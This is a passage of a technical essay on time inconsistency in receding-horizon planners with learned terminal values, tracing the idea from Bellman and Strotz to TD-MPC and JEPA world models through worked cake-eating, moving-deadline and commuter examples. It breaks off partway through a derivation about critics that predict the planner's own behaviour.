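# Time inconsistency in receding-horizon planners with learned terminal value estimates

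## How receding-horizon planners work and what it means for a plan to be consistent

A receding-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, finds the best sequence of actions over those steps, takes the first action, and then plans again from the state it reaches. Engineers call this method model predictive control, or MPC. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s. Researchers now build robot controllers the same way, using neural networks instead of hand-written equations to make the predictions.

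A receding-horizon planner makes a new plan at each step, so it does not have to follow its previous one. This is often an advantage, because the old plan may no longer fit if, for example, the floor was slippery and the arm ended up somewhere unexpected. But the planner can also drop its plan when everything has gone as predicted and its cost function has not changed. Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency.

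### One planning cycle

Each cycle begins with an observation, such as a robot's camera image, which an encoder network compresses into a list of numbers called the latent state. The planner then considers candidate sequences of $H$ actions, where $H$ is the horizon. It uses a world model (a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action) to predict the states each sequence would pass through. The planner scores every candidate, executes the first action of the best one, observes the result and repeats the cycle with the planning window moved forward one step.

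The score of a candidate is

$$J_H(s_t;\,a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}) \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \;+\; \hat V(s_{t+H}).$$

Here $c$ is the stage cost, the penalty for a single step. It is the same function at every step and every replanning. The last term, $\hat V$, is the terminal value, a single number that estimates the total cost after the horizon. Without it, a car planning five steps ahead would not account for a cliff at step six. When a trained network supplies the terminal value, that network is called the critic. The planner minimises this formula, but many papers maximise rewards instead, which only changes the sign. For example, Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, add up $H$ predicted rewards and a learned value for the end of the plan, and shrink each term by a constant factor for every step of delay.

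A robot has too many possible action sequences to try them all, so most planners search by sampling. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of random sequences from a bell curve, scores them with the world model and keeps the best few. It then refits the curve to those and repeats the process for a set number of rounds. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes one standard setting, which draws 300 sequences a round for 30 rounds and keeps ten each time, so a single plan takes 9,000 evaluations. Hansen and colleagues use a similar method called MPPI, which averages the best candidates, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

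Their planner starts each search from the previous plan, shifted by one step, but with a wide spread around it, so the old plan influences the new one without determining it.

Planners also differ in execution stride, the number of planned steps they carry out before replanning. Hansen and colleagues' planner executes one action. The official open-loop planner in *Search or Scoring?* executes all six steps of its plan, so it cannot revise the plan partway through, whether or not a revision would be justified.

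### Bellman's principle and time consistency

The optimal value function, $V^*$, gives for each state the best total achievable from there over the whole future, which in terms of cost means the lowest. (The total has to be finite, either because the task ends or because later costs shrink at a constant rate. The formulas here leave that shrinking out.) Richard Bellman's principle of optimality is a statement about the tails of optimal plans: whatever the first steps of such a plan are, the rest of it must be optimal from the state that those steps lead to. For any number of steps $H$,

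$$V^*(s_t) \;=\; \min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \left[\, \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) + V^*(s_{t+H}) \right].$$

The expression in brackets is the planner's score, except that it uses $V^*$ where the planner uses an estimate. This similarity gives reason to hope that a good critic makes a short-horizon planner behave like a long-horizon one.

Yong (2012), in *A Deterministic Linear Quadratic Time-Inconsistent Optimal Control Problem*, explains why the principle implies that an optimal plan stays optimal as it is carried out. If a planner followed an optimal plan partway and a lower-cost continuation existed from the state it reached, then the steps already taken plus that continuation would cost less than the optimal plan. That is impossible, so the rest of the plan is still optimal and a planner that reconsiders has no reason to leave it. Yong calls this property time-consistency. The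 proof requires the remaining steps to add up to the same cost whether the planner calculates it at the start or partway through.

When chance affects what happens, a plan has to be a rule that gives an action for each situation that might come up. For this case, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines an agent as time-consistent if the action it picks for a given situation does not depend on when it picks it. For example, if a time-consistent agent plans to turn left should it reach a junction, it will still want to turn left when it gets there.

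### Strotz's problem and the moving horizon

Yong traces remarks on inconsistent behaviour back to David Hume in 1739, but credits the economist Robert Strotz with the first mathematical treatment. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Strotz imagines a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period with a known end. The person picks the plan that looks best today and is free to reconsider it later. Generally, the person will not keep to the plan, even if every expectation about future tastes and means comes true.

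In Strotz's model, time inconsistency comes from how the person discounts the future. The weight on a future pleasure depends on its distance from the present, so the weight on a given date changes as that date approaches. If next year counts for much more than the year after only because it is nearer, their relative weight will change once next year arrives. Strotz proved that only discounting at a constant rate per unit of time avoids this, because the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) makes the same distinction between constant-rate and other discounting for systems with random disturbances and no end date.

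Receding-horizon planners have a different defect, which is that the end of their planning window moves. The window always ends $H$ steps ahead of the current step, whereas Strotz's consumer always plans to the same final date $T$. The planners' stage cost is fixed, and they may discount at the constant rate that Strotz found consistent, or not at all.

Lattimore and Hutter show that the two problems are nevertheless related. A planner with a constant look-ahead and no terminal value in effect gives weight 1 to every step inside the window and weight 0 to every step beyond it. This is also a discount function, and it can make plans inconsistent because a step's weight changes from 0 to 1 once the window reaches it. An agent with a fixed end date is consistent. In their example of inconsistency, an agent has a horizon of two steps and a reward that grows the longer it waits. At the first step,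 the agent plans to wait once and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, the window has moved to include a slightly larger reward, so the agent decides to wait once more. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing.

Strotz described two options for a person who recognises their own time inconsistency. They can bind themselves in advance, or choose from the start the best plan that they will actually follow. Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, argue that the second option makes little sense for a moving horizon. To predict tomorrow's choice, the planner must look as far as tomorrow's horizon, which lies a day beyond today's. Predicting each later choice requires looking further still, until the planner is planning over the entire future and no longer has a moving horizon. Cohen and Elliott therefore study the naive planner, which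 ignores its own later replanning, and show in a simple investment problem that its decisions are not time-consistent in general. This matters in practice for banks, which under Basel II measured market risk over a ten-day window that moved forward each day.

### Revisions and reversals

Suppose Anna decides on Monday to clean the gutters on Saturday, expecting dry weather. On Saturday a storm comes, and she puts the job off for a week. This is a justified plan revision, because she has learned something. If Monday's plan had included "if it storms, wait a week", the storm would not have changed the plan. Now suppose Saturday is dry, as expected, and the gutters are as full as before, but Anna puts the job off anyway. This is a plan reversal, which is a change of plan for a situation that the earlier plan had foreseen, with nothing new learned. Only a planner that makes reversals is time-inconsistent.

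In a machine, it is harder to tell a reversal from a justified response to new information. A learned world model is never exactly right, so every observation provides some new information, and some changes of plan are justified responses to it. Random search can also change the plan, because two searches from the same state with the same objective can return different plans. An experimenter who counts every change in a robot's plan as a reversal will therefore overcount reversals, perhaps by a lot.

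### Where such planners are in use

Much current research builds on TD-MPC, a system by Hansen and colleagues. The name refers to temporal-difference learning, which trains a critic by moving its estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus its estimate for the next state. This update requires an action for the next state. Running the whole planner to find that action would take a lot of compute, so TD-MPC gets it from a separate policy network, trained to pick actions that the critic rates highly. A policy used this way is called the nominal policy. The critic therefore estimates the total reward if the nominal policy chose every action after the horizon, but the planner will actually still be choosing them.

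*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks the second version, TD-MPC2, among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, where actions are forces or joint angles. Its successor, Newt, trains one language-conditioned world model across hundreds of tasks, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other variants, such as BMPC, BOOM and PL-MPC, change how the critic and the policy learn. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) compares several of them on simulated humanoids and dogs.

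Another group of planners uses joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that predict the next latent state without reconstructing the image. They usually need no reward. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for actions that bring the final predicted state close to it. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) gives the usual method, in which the cross-entropy method ranks candidates only by the squared distance between the last latent state and the goal's. In the formula above, all the stage costs are then zero and only the terminal value remains. If the horizon keeps its length, replanning also moves the deadline, because each new plan is chosen to end near the goal $H$ steps after it is made. Some of these systems replan often. *LePlanner* (2026), in its main configuration, replans after executing one block of actions.

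Latent distance is an unreliable estimate of the remaining cost. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction does not determine this distance. Stretching the latent space along one axis preserves a perfect world model's accuracy but can reverse which of two goals is nearer. Walls also cause problems, because a spot just behind one may look close but require a long detour. Sommer and Schilling replace the distance with a critic that estimates how far a state is from the goal in time. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) keeps the distance but trains the latent space so that distances match such a value.

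The JEPA planners grew out of Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposed an agent that would learn a world model and plan with it. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the agent's cost module has two parts. An intrinsic cost, "hard-wired and immutable", measures immediate discomfort such as damage, and a trainable critic predicts future values of that cost. The agent aims to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run. This is close to the formula above, with the intrinsic cost as an unchanging stage cost function and the critic as the learned terminal value.

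Critics of the proposal have mostly focused on other parts of the design. The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the architecture could lead to controllable and kind AI only if somebody solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost. Time inconsistency is a separate concern, because an agent with exactly the right intrinsic cost could still fail to carry out its plans.

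LeCun has left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat has said that the company is still researching and building, and it has announced no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which relays a TechCrunch report. LeCun's 2022 paper also imagined a hierarchy of JEPAs working at different timescales, which *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes as a blueprint without a concrete training objective. In October 2026 a team including LeCun and Rabbat published a trained version, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). It plans coarsely at the top level and passes the predicted states down as subgoals for finer planners, which raised success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%. Each level has its own planner, and in closed-loop use the whole stack replans after executing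 the first part of the plan. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up from November, notes that one failed search near the top can give every level below a bad subgoal.

H-JEPA's planner still scores plans by latent distance and has no critic. So for now, LeCun's proposed combination of a fixed cost and a learned estimate of its future values is easier to study in the TD-MPC family than in his own line of work.

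Bellman's formula suggests that a perfect critic would stop the reversals, but a trained critic is only an approximation, and in TD-MPC it estimates future return under a policy different from the planner's. The reversals can do harm. The agent that waits forever loses everything, and in principle an outsider could exploit an inconsistent planner with a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Yet Lattimore and Hutter, who built that agent, also remark that game-playing programs have long searched to a fixed depth and that this seldom seems to cause problems.

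## Why plans change although the cost function is fixed

At step $t$, a planner with a horizon of $H$ steps adds up the costs of steps $t$ to $t+H-1$, and at the next step it adds up those of steps $t+1$ to $t+H$. Even with a fixed stage cost, the two sums cover different steps, so the actions that minimise one may not minimise the other.

Suppose the planner carries out step $t$ and everything goes as predicted. The cost of that step is now spent, and no later choice can alter it. The score of the plan from here on is related to the old score by

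$$J_{\text{new}} \;=\; J_{\text{old}} - c(s_t,a_t) \;+\; \Big[\, c(s_{t+H},a_{t+H}) + \hat V(s_{t+H+1}) - \hat V(s_{t+H}) \,\Big].$$

Only the bracket can make the planner change its plan. It adds the cost of the step that has just entered the window and replaces the terminal value at the old end of the window with the terminal value one step later. Without a terminal value, the bracket is just the cost of the new step, which the first plan left out.

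### A cake eaten two steps at a time

An agent has one cake, which it can eat over as many steps as it likes. Eating an amount $x$ in one step gives a reward of $\sqrt{x}$, so the agent gets more total reward by spreading the cake out. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The agent looks two steps ahead and has no terminal value, so it assigns zero value to any cake left after the second step.

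At the first step the agent divides the cake into $a$ for now and $b$ for the next step, and maximises $\sqrt{a} + 0.9\sqrt{b}$ with $a+b=1$. At the best division, moving a crumb from one step to the other gains nothing:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{a}} = \frac{0.9}{2\sqrt{b}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = 0.81\,a, \quad a = \frac{1}{1.81} = 0.5525, \quad b = 0.4475.$$

The agent eats 0.5525 and plans again. It has 0.4475 left, as it expected, and its first plan was to eat all of that at the second step. But the window now covers the second and third steps, so the agent splits the remainder in the same proportion as before. It eats 0.247 and saves 0.200 for the third step, when it will again eat about 55% of what is left and save the rest.

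| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made at step 1 | 0.5525 | 0.4475 | – | – |
| Plan made at step 2 | | 0.2472 | 0.2003 | – |
| Plan made at step 3 | | | 0.1106 | 0.0896 |
| What the agent eats | 0.5525 | 0.2472 | 0.1106 | 0.0495 |
| Best possible schedule | 0.1900 | 0.1539 | 0.1247 | 0.1010 |

This is a plan reversal in the strict sense, because the agent foresaw the situation and learned nothing new. It also makes the agent better off, since the replanning agent collects 1.87 over its life, while an agent that kept to the first plan would collect 1.35 and then have no cake. The best possible schedule is to eat 19% of the remaining cake at every step, which would collect 2.29. The first plan was bad because it gave no weight to the third step or later ones, and replanning partly corrects this.

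By the first plan's measure, though, the reversal is a loss, because the agent gets 1.19 over the first two steps instead of the 1.35 it planned for. Whether a reversal counts as harm therefore depends on the period over which reward is summed.

A longer horizon brings the replanning agent closer to the optimum. It collects 2.08 with a horizon of three steps and 2.23 with five, and it comes within 0.01 of the optimum with ten. The reversals also shrink but don't disappear. At a horizon of ten, the agent plans to eat 0.175 at the second step but then eats 0.170. To remove the reversals at a short horizon, the agent would need an accurate terminal value for leftover cake.

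### When a moving window matters

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if the weights each later plan gives to future steps are a constant multiple of the weights the first plan gave to the same steps. The cake-eater's weights do not meet this condition.

The cake-eater's first plan gives the second and third steps weights of 0.9 and 0, while its second plan gives them weights of 1 and 0.9. The second pair is not a multiple of the first, because no multiple of 0 is 0.9. If the agent instead counted every future step with the same discount, the first plan's weights on those steps would be 0.9 and 0.81. Dividing both by 0.9 gives the second plan's weights, so the agent would have no reason to change its plan.

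Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the ranking of plans, which proves one half of the result. To prove the other half, Lattimore and Hutter give the agent a choice between an earlier reward and a later one, with sizes chosen so that the agent rates them equally when it first plans. A consistent agent must still rate them equally when it plans again, so the ratio between the two weights cannot change. Repeating the argument for other pairs of dates shows that none of the ratios can change. The condition is for consistency in every environment, so an agent that fails it may still behave consistently in a particular task.

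A horizon can therefore move without causing inconsistency, provided that it has no sharp cutoff. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the distance within which half of the total weight lies. With a constant discount of 0.9, this is about seven steps. The horizon moves forward with the agent, but the relative weights of any two dates stay the same. An agent can even become more farsighted with age and remain consistent. In Hutter's example, calendar step $k$ has a weight of $1/(k(k+1))$, so the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. The fixed-depth search used in chess programs does have a sharp cutoff, and Hutter warns that it can produce "agents that change their mind".

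*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to the agent wrongly predicting its own later actions. The cake example fits this account well. The agent has a perfect model of the cake, but at the first step it expects to eat 0.4475 at the next step, when it will actually eat 0.247.

### A deadline that keeps moving

Replanning helped the agent abandon a bad plan in the cake example, but it can also make an agent abandon a good one. Suppose an agent is a distance of 1 from a goal and must arrive within five steps. Moving a distance $u$ in one step costs $u^2$. For a given total distance, the sum of squares is smallest when all the steps are equal, so the agent plans five steps of 0.2 at a total cost of 0.2. If it followed this plan, it would arrive on time.

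After the first step the gap is 0.8. The old plan would close it in four more steps of 0.2, at a further cost of 0.16. But the planner again allows itself five steps, and five steps of 0.16 cost only 0.128. So it slows down. At each replanning it closes a fifth of whatever gap remains, which leaves

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^5 = 0.33$$

of the distance at the moment when it had originally planned to arrive. After ten steps 0.11 is left, and after twenty steps 0.01. The agent never arrives.

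A longer horizon does not help in this case. With a ten-step horizon, 0.35 of the distance remains when the first deadline passes, and this fraction approaches 0.37 as the horizon grows. An agent that kept the original deadline, planning over five steps, then four, then three, would choose 0.2 every time and reach the goal.

The two examples have such different outcomes because their cost functions differ. The cake-eater gets a reward for every bite, so extending the window adds rewards that it should have counted from the start. In the deadline example, the stage cost penalises effort but not distance from the goal. The deadline is therefore the agent's only reason to move, and every replanning postpones it. In the planner's formula, the deadline is a terminal value of zero at the goal and infinity everywhere else, so adding some terminal value is not enough to stop reversals.

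*LePlanner* describes the same failure in planning with learned world models and calls it "horizon-reset procrastination". Its standard objective scores only the end of the plan, five blocks of actions ahead. When test cases were grouped by the true distance to the goal, the predicted distance under this objective was lowest at the fifth block in every group, even when the goal was one block away. Under a modified objective that favored arriving and then staying, the lowest point came at the goal's true distance. The planner can approach the goal indefinitely under the standard objective because arriving early doesn't improve the score and the deadline resets with each new plan. This can happen even though the objective doesn't penalize effort, so the planner saves nothing by delaying.

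### Plans that allow for chance

In both examples so far, the world was perfectly predictable. A real planner will often end up in a state it did not expect, so its plan needs to cover such states. In *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) work out what kind of plan remains optimal when the problem is solved again at later steps. They consider a decision maker who manages a stock up to a fixed final date $T$, incurring a cost at each step and another at the end.

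If the model is exact, a fixed list of actions is enough, by Bellman's principle. If a disturbance makes the stock at the second step slightly higher or lower than predicted, planning again generally gives a different action, because the list was optimal for the predicted stock. This change is not inconsistency, since the list did not specify what to do at any other stock level.

The remedy is to plan with a rule instead of a list. Let $V_t(x)$ be the lowest expected cost from date $t$ onwards with stock $x$. When the disturbances $W$ at different dates are independent, Bellman's method computes it backwards from the end:

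$$V_t(x) = \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, L_t(x,u,W_{t+1}) + V_{t+1}(f_t(x,u,W_{t+1})) \,\big],$$

where $L_t$ is the cost of the step and $f_t$ gives the next stock. The best action for stock $x$ at date $t$ depends on $x$ and $t$, and does not depend on when the decision maker did the calculation. A decision maker who replans every day would get the same rule every day.

Keeping to a plan requires a fixed end date as well as a rule for every contingency. Cohen and Elliott give an example in which the plan covers every contingency but still changes when the planning window moves. A risk-averse investor who looks two periods ahead holds one risky asset, which can be sold at any time but not bought back. In the first period, the price is equally likely to rise by 1 or fall by 0.1. In the second it rises by 0.1 or falls by 10, and in the third it rises by 100 or falls by 0.1.

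At the start, the planning window covers a decent first period and a terrible second one, so the investor plans to sell after the first. Once the first period is over, the third enters the window, and the chance of gaining 100 makes it worth holding the asset through the second. The investor keeps the asset whether the price rose or fell, so the first period's outcome doesn't cause the change. Over the original two periods, holding on is worth −2.49, compared with 0.19 for the original plan. Over all three periods it is worth 0.47, so this reversal also helps. Cohen and Elliott chose a time-consistent risk measure so that the inconsistency would arise "purely because of the short horizon".

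A limit on risk can also break consistency, even with a fixed end date. For example, suppose a dam operator must keep the chance of an empty reservoir at the end of summer to 5%. In spring, the operator might accept a 20% chance after a dry June because the chance after a wet June is close to zero. If June is dry and the operator plans again with the same 5% limit, the operator will hold back more water than originally planned, even though the original plan allowed for a dry June. Carpentier and colleagues prove this in general and show that consistency returns if the rule depends on the whole probability distribution of the stock as well as its current level, but they also say that solving such a problem is intractable in practice.

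### Planners that ignore their own learning

The dam operator knows how likely rain is, but many planners have to learn such probabilities. In principle this changes little, because the planner's beliefs can become part of the state. A rule then assigns an action to each combination of stock and beliefs, and Bayes' law, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, determines how each observation changes the beliefs. If the planner maximises expected reward up to a fixed date, or with constant discounting, the earlier argument for a rule still holds. The plan already specifies how the planner's actions will change as it learns.

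In *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, Ma and Zhang (2026) solve a household's savings problem in which income, interest rates and discounting follow unknown probabilities. They add the household's beliefs about those probabilities to the state and prove that a unique best savings rule still exists.

Plans can also change because the planner does not maximise expected reward. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed that, given some minimal assumptions, essentially every other way of deciding under uncertainty leads to dynamic inconsistency. A planner that instead minimises regret, meaning the shortfall from the best option in hindsight, may therefore reverse its plans even without a moving window.

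Treating beliefs as part of the state takes a lot of computation, so most planners plan as if their current beliefs were final, take an action, then update their beliefs anyway and plan again. Economists call this anticipated utility, after David Kreps's lecture *Anticipated Utility and Dynamic Choice* (1998). The lecture opens with a game against a randomly chosen business student, repeated with a 1% chance of ending after each round. A player might understandably not work out in advance how to respond to everything the student might do.

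A commuter has ten days of driving ahead. The usual road takes 30 minutes. A new road takes either 20 or 36 minutes, with equal probability, and will take the same time every day. Its expected time is 28 minutes, so if the commuter ignores learning, the plan is to use it on all ten days. If the first trip takes 36 minutes, the commuter changes plans and goes back to the old road. A commuter who allowed for learning would have planned from the start to try the new road and go back if it was slow. Both would take the same roads and spend the same total time driving, although only the first would have changed plans.

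If the new road takes 44 minutes when it is slow, its average is 32 minutes, compared with 30 for the old road, so the commuter who ignores learning never tries it. The commuter who accounts for learning tries it once. With probability one half, this saves ten minutes a day for ten days; otherwise, the commuter loses 14 minutes once. The expected saving is 43 minutes. The commuter who ignores learning misses this saving without ever changing plans, so an observer who only counted changes of plan would not detect the loss.

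Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, calculated the size of this loss in a realistic problem, where a central bank is unsure which of two models of the economy is true. In the first, higher inflation reduces unemployment. In the second, only unexpected inflation does, so planned inflation does not reduce it. The bank assigns a probability $\alpha$ to the first model and updates it every quarter.

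One version of the bank treats its belief $\alpha$ as part of the state, so it may choose a policy partly for what it will reveal. The other plans as if $\alpha$ will stay fixed, setting $\alpha_{t+s} = \alpha_t$ for all future dates, but still updates it later by Bayes' law. The first version can never do worse, because it could always copy the second. In the calibration to American data up to the early 1960s, it barely does better, with a gap below 0.000025 when the values run from roughly −0.035 to −0.005.

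This result favors simple planners, but it may not carry over to robots. The model economy has random shocks that help distinguish the two theories whatever the bank does, while a robot that never tries to pick up a cup by its handle gets no such evidence. *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making* (Cogley and Sargent, 2008) reports a similar result for consumers who smooth their spending over time. The same shortcut came closer to the exact Bayesian solution than the common alternative, which is to assume that the consumer already knows the true probabilities.

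When such a planner changes course after learning something, the change is a revision rather than a reversal. It is still a sign of a poor plan if the planner could have allowed for what it learned.

### Models that change between plans

Bayesian updating is safe to plan around because the planner expects tomorrow's probability, on average, to equal today's. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent prove this for the central bank in their model. The bank can foresee that its beliefs will change but not in which direction, because if it could foresee the direction, it should already have changed them.

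A planner that re-estimates its model by some other method has no such guarantee. Dawid studies an economy in *Long Horizon versus Short Horizon Planning in Dynamic Optimization Problems* whose planner decides each period how much output to consume and how much to invest. The planner does not know the production function, which gives the output from a given amount of capital. It sees only the current output and rate of return. In the simplest version, it draws a straight line through that point, plans over an infinite future as if the line were correct, consumes for one period and then draws a new line.

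The plan changes because output at the new capital stock differs from what the planner's line implied. This happens even though the window doesn't move, no random shock hits the economy, and the planner predicts the next period's capital stock exactly. Returns to capital diminish, so the true output curve bends below any line tangent to it. The planner therefore always overestimates output at other stocks, unlike a Bayesian, whose errors don't all go in the same direction. It never corrects this bias because it fits each new line without using past observations.

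This can make a long horizon worse than a short one. Dawid compares the infinite-horizon plan with a two-period rule of thumb that values next period's capital as if the stock would stay constant from then on. When people care only about consumption, the long plan comes closer to optimal behaviour near the steady state. When they also value the capital itself and the optimal path fluctuates, long-horizon planning can destabilise the economy while the rule of thumb performs better, probably because a long plan accumulates the errors of a model that is accurate only locally. Dawid's planner is deliberately crude, but a neural network trained on recent data can also be accurate near familiar states and wrong further away. If training continues while the system acts, its plans can change after every update, even when it reaches exactly the state it predicted.

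### Near-ties

A small change in the model can be enough to change the plan. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by either of two corridors, with estimated costs of 10.00 and 10.05. If its estimate for the first corridor rises by 1%, to 10.10, the second becomes the better choice and the robot sets off in a different direction.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, gives examples of such behaviour in a robot navigating a grid. In one, two corridors of equal length lead around an obstacle, and the robot replans at every tick. A rounding error, the order in which the search algorithm stores its options, or a small learned penalty that fades with time can each decide which corridor the planner chooses, so the planned first step alternates between right and up. In another, the costs of three cells near the start fluctuate by about 1%, and the planner keeps changing its first few steps for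 almost no gain. Howard calls this plan churn and measures it by how often the robot replans and by how many edits turn one plan's opening steps into the next one's. Because the examples are constructed, they show how churn can arise but are little evidence of how common it is in working robots.

Movement often settles a near-tie between routes. After one step into the first corridor, the robot is one cell closer to the goal by that route and one cell further from it by the other, so a 1% fluctuation in the values of a few cells will not make it turn back. The robot will keep switching only if something cancels this progress. Howard gives the example of a rule that looks only one cell ahead and always moves to the neighbour with the lowest "fear" value. Cell A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours have 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves from A to the cell with 0.3. A is then the lowest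 neighbour again, so the robot moves back. It repeats this forever because the rule does not account for progress towards the goal.

The suggested remedies are to commit to a plan for a few steps, smooth the cost estimates over time, or switch only if the new plan is better by some margin. In the example above, for instance, a margin of 0.1 would keep the robot in its first corridor, and its estimated cost at that decision would be at most 0.1 higher than if it switched.

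A margin of that size would not have stopped the cake-eater from changing its plan. At the second step, finishing the cake as planned scores 0.67 over the new window, while the new plan scores 0.90. A margin wide enough to prevent the change would have left the cake-eater with no cake after two steps.

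## What a terminal value must satisfy for plans to hold

With an exact value for leftover cake, the cake-eater would keep to its plans at any horizon. Trained critics are only approximate, so it also matters how much a given error can hurt performance, and whether replanning reduces or increases that harm.

### The exact value function

Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, let $s'$ be the state it leads to, and let $\gamma$ be the discount per step, which is 0.9 for the cake. One step of planning turns any estimate $V$ of what the states are worth into a new estimate:

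$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

If the next state is random, $V(s')$ is the average of $V$ over the possible next states. Planning $H$ steps ahead means applying $T$ to the critic $\hat V$ $H$ times. The plan's first action is therefore the best one when $T^{H-1}\hat V$ gives the value of the next state, as Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. The second action is the best one when $T^{H-2}\hat V$ gives that value, and so on until the last action, for which the critic itself gives it.

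The planner thus has a separate rule for each number of steps left in its window. After it takes one step, its old plan uses the rule for $H-1$ steps left, while its new plan uses the rule for $H$ steps left. If the two rules give different actions in the current state, the planner does not take the action it had planned.

With $V^*$ as the critic, every rule picks the action that maximises $r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')$, because Bellman's equation, $TV^* = V^*$, implies that $T^jV^* = V^*$ for every $j$. *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2022) explains that an agent that does this in every state is optimal, and that in a discounted problem no other function solves the equation. So the planner takes an optimal action whether it looks one step ahead or a hundred, and it has no reason to change its plan. If two actions tie, it may plan one and take the other, but it loses nothing because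 both are optimal.

The proof assumes an exact model and an exact search. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) add two conditions in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*. They state the result only for problems without constraints beyond the horizon, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles, because they cannot compute the exact value under such constraints. The planner must also use the same discount as the critic.

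The discount is easy to get wrong because model predictive control usually omits it, as Bertsekas (2024) notes in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, while reinforcement learning usually includes it. Suppose the cake-eater's critic is exact for a discount of 0.9, but the planner does not discount within its two-step window. It plans to eat 0.138 of the cake at each of the first two steps but eats only 0.119 at the second, so the plan fails to hold even though the critic is exact for its own objective.

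### The cake with a critic

The exact value of an amount $w$ of cake is $\sqrt{w/0.19}$, or about $2.29\sqrt{w}$. The table shows what the two-step planner does when its critic returns this value multiplied by a constant.

| Critic as a share of the true value | Eats at step 1 | Plans for step 2 | Eats at step 2 | Lifetime reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no critic) | 0.553 | 0.447 | 0.247 | 19% |
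| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.303 | 0.234 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.3% |
| 1 (exact) | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.093 | 5% |

With the exact critic, the agent eats 19% of the remaining cake at every step, as planned. If the critic undervalues leftovers, the agent plans to eat too much at the second step and then eats less than planned. Overvaluing them has the opposite effect.

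As the critic's error shrinks, the agent's loss shrinks much faster. An agent whose critic's estimates are 50% too low loses 7% of its lifetime reward, but one whose critic's estimates are 10% too low loses only 0.3%. Bertsekas explains this pattern by showing that planning with a critic amounts to one step of Newton's method for solving Bellman's equation. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent line, and close to the solution each step roughly squares the error. He works this out in detail for a linear system with quadratic costs and argues that the idea carries over to most other problems.

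A longer horizon widens the range of critics for which this works. In a finite, discounted problem, a long enough horizon makes the planner optimal however wrong the critic is. The required length depends on the size of the critic's error and on the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. Even then, only the first action of each plan is certain to be right, so the planner may still reverse later actions, but these reversals do no harm.

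A planner can also keep to its plans and still do badly. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 100 to an untouched cake and zero to any smaller amount. At each step, the agent plans to eat nothing for the next two steps, so it never eats, even though it never reverses a plan.

### A critic that predicts the planner's own behaviour

The exact value function describes the best possible future, which a planner with limited foresight may never achieve. It might seem enough for the critic to describe what the planner will actually achieve, given all its later replanning. This would also answer Cohen and Elliott's objection that a planner must look further ahead each time it predicts its own choices, because the critic would supply the predictions.

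Take a problem with finitely many states and actions, a discount below 1, an exact model and an exact search. Let $\mu$ be the planner's behaviour when it replans at every step, and let $V^\mu$ be the total discounted reward it collects from each state. If the critic equals $V^\mu$, it must also equal $V^*$.

Following $\mu$ for one step and then collecting $V^\mu$ gives $V^\mu$, by definition. The best action for that step gives at least as much, so $V^\mu \le TV^\mu$. Raising the value of later states can never lower the value of earlier ones, so applying $T$ to both sides keeps the inequality. Doing this repeatedly gives

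$$V^\mu \;\le\; TV^\mu \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; T^{H-1}V^\mu \;\le\; T^{H}V^\mu .$$

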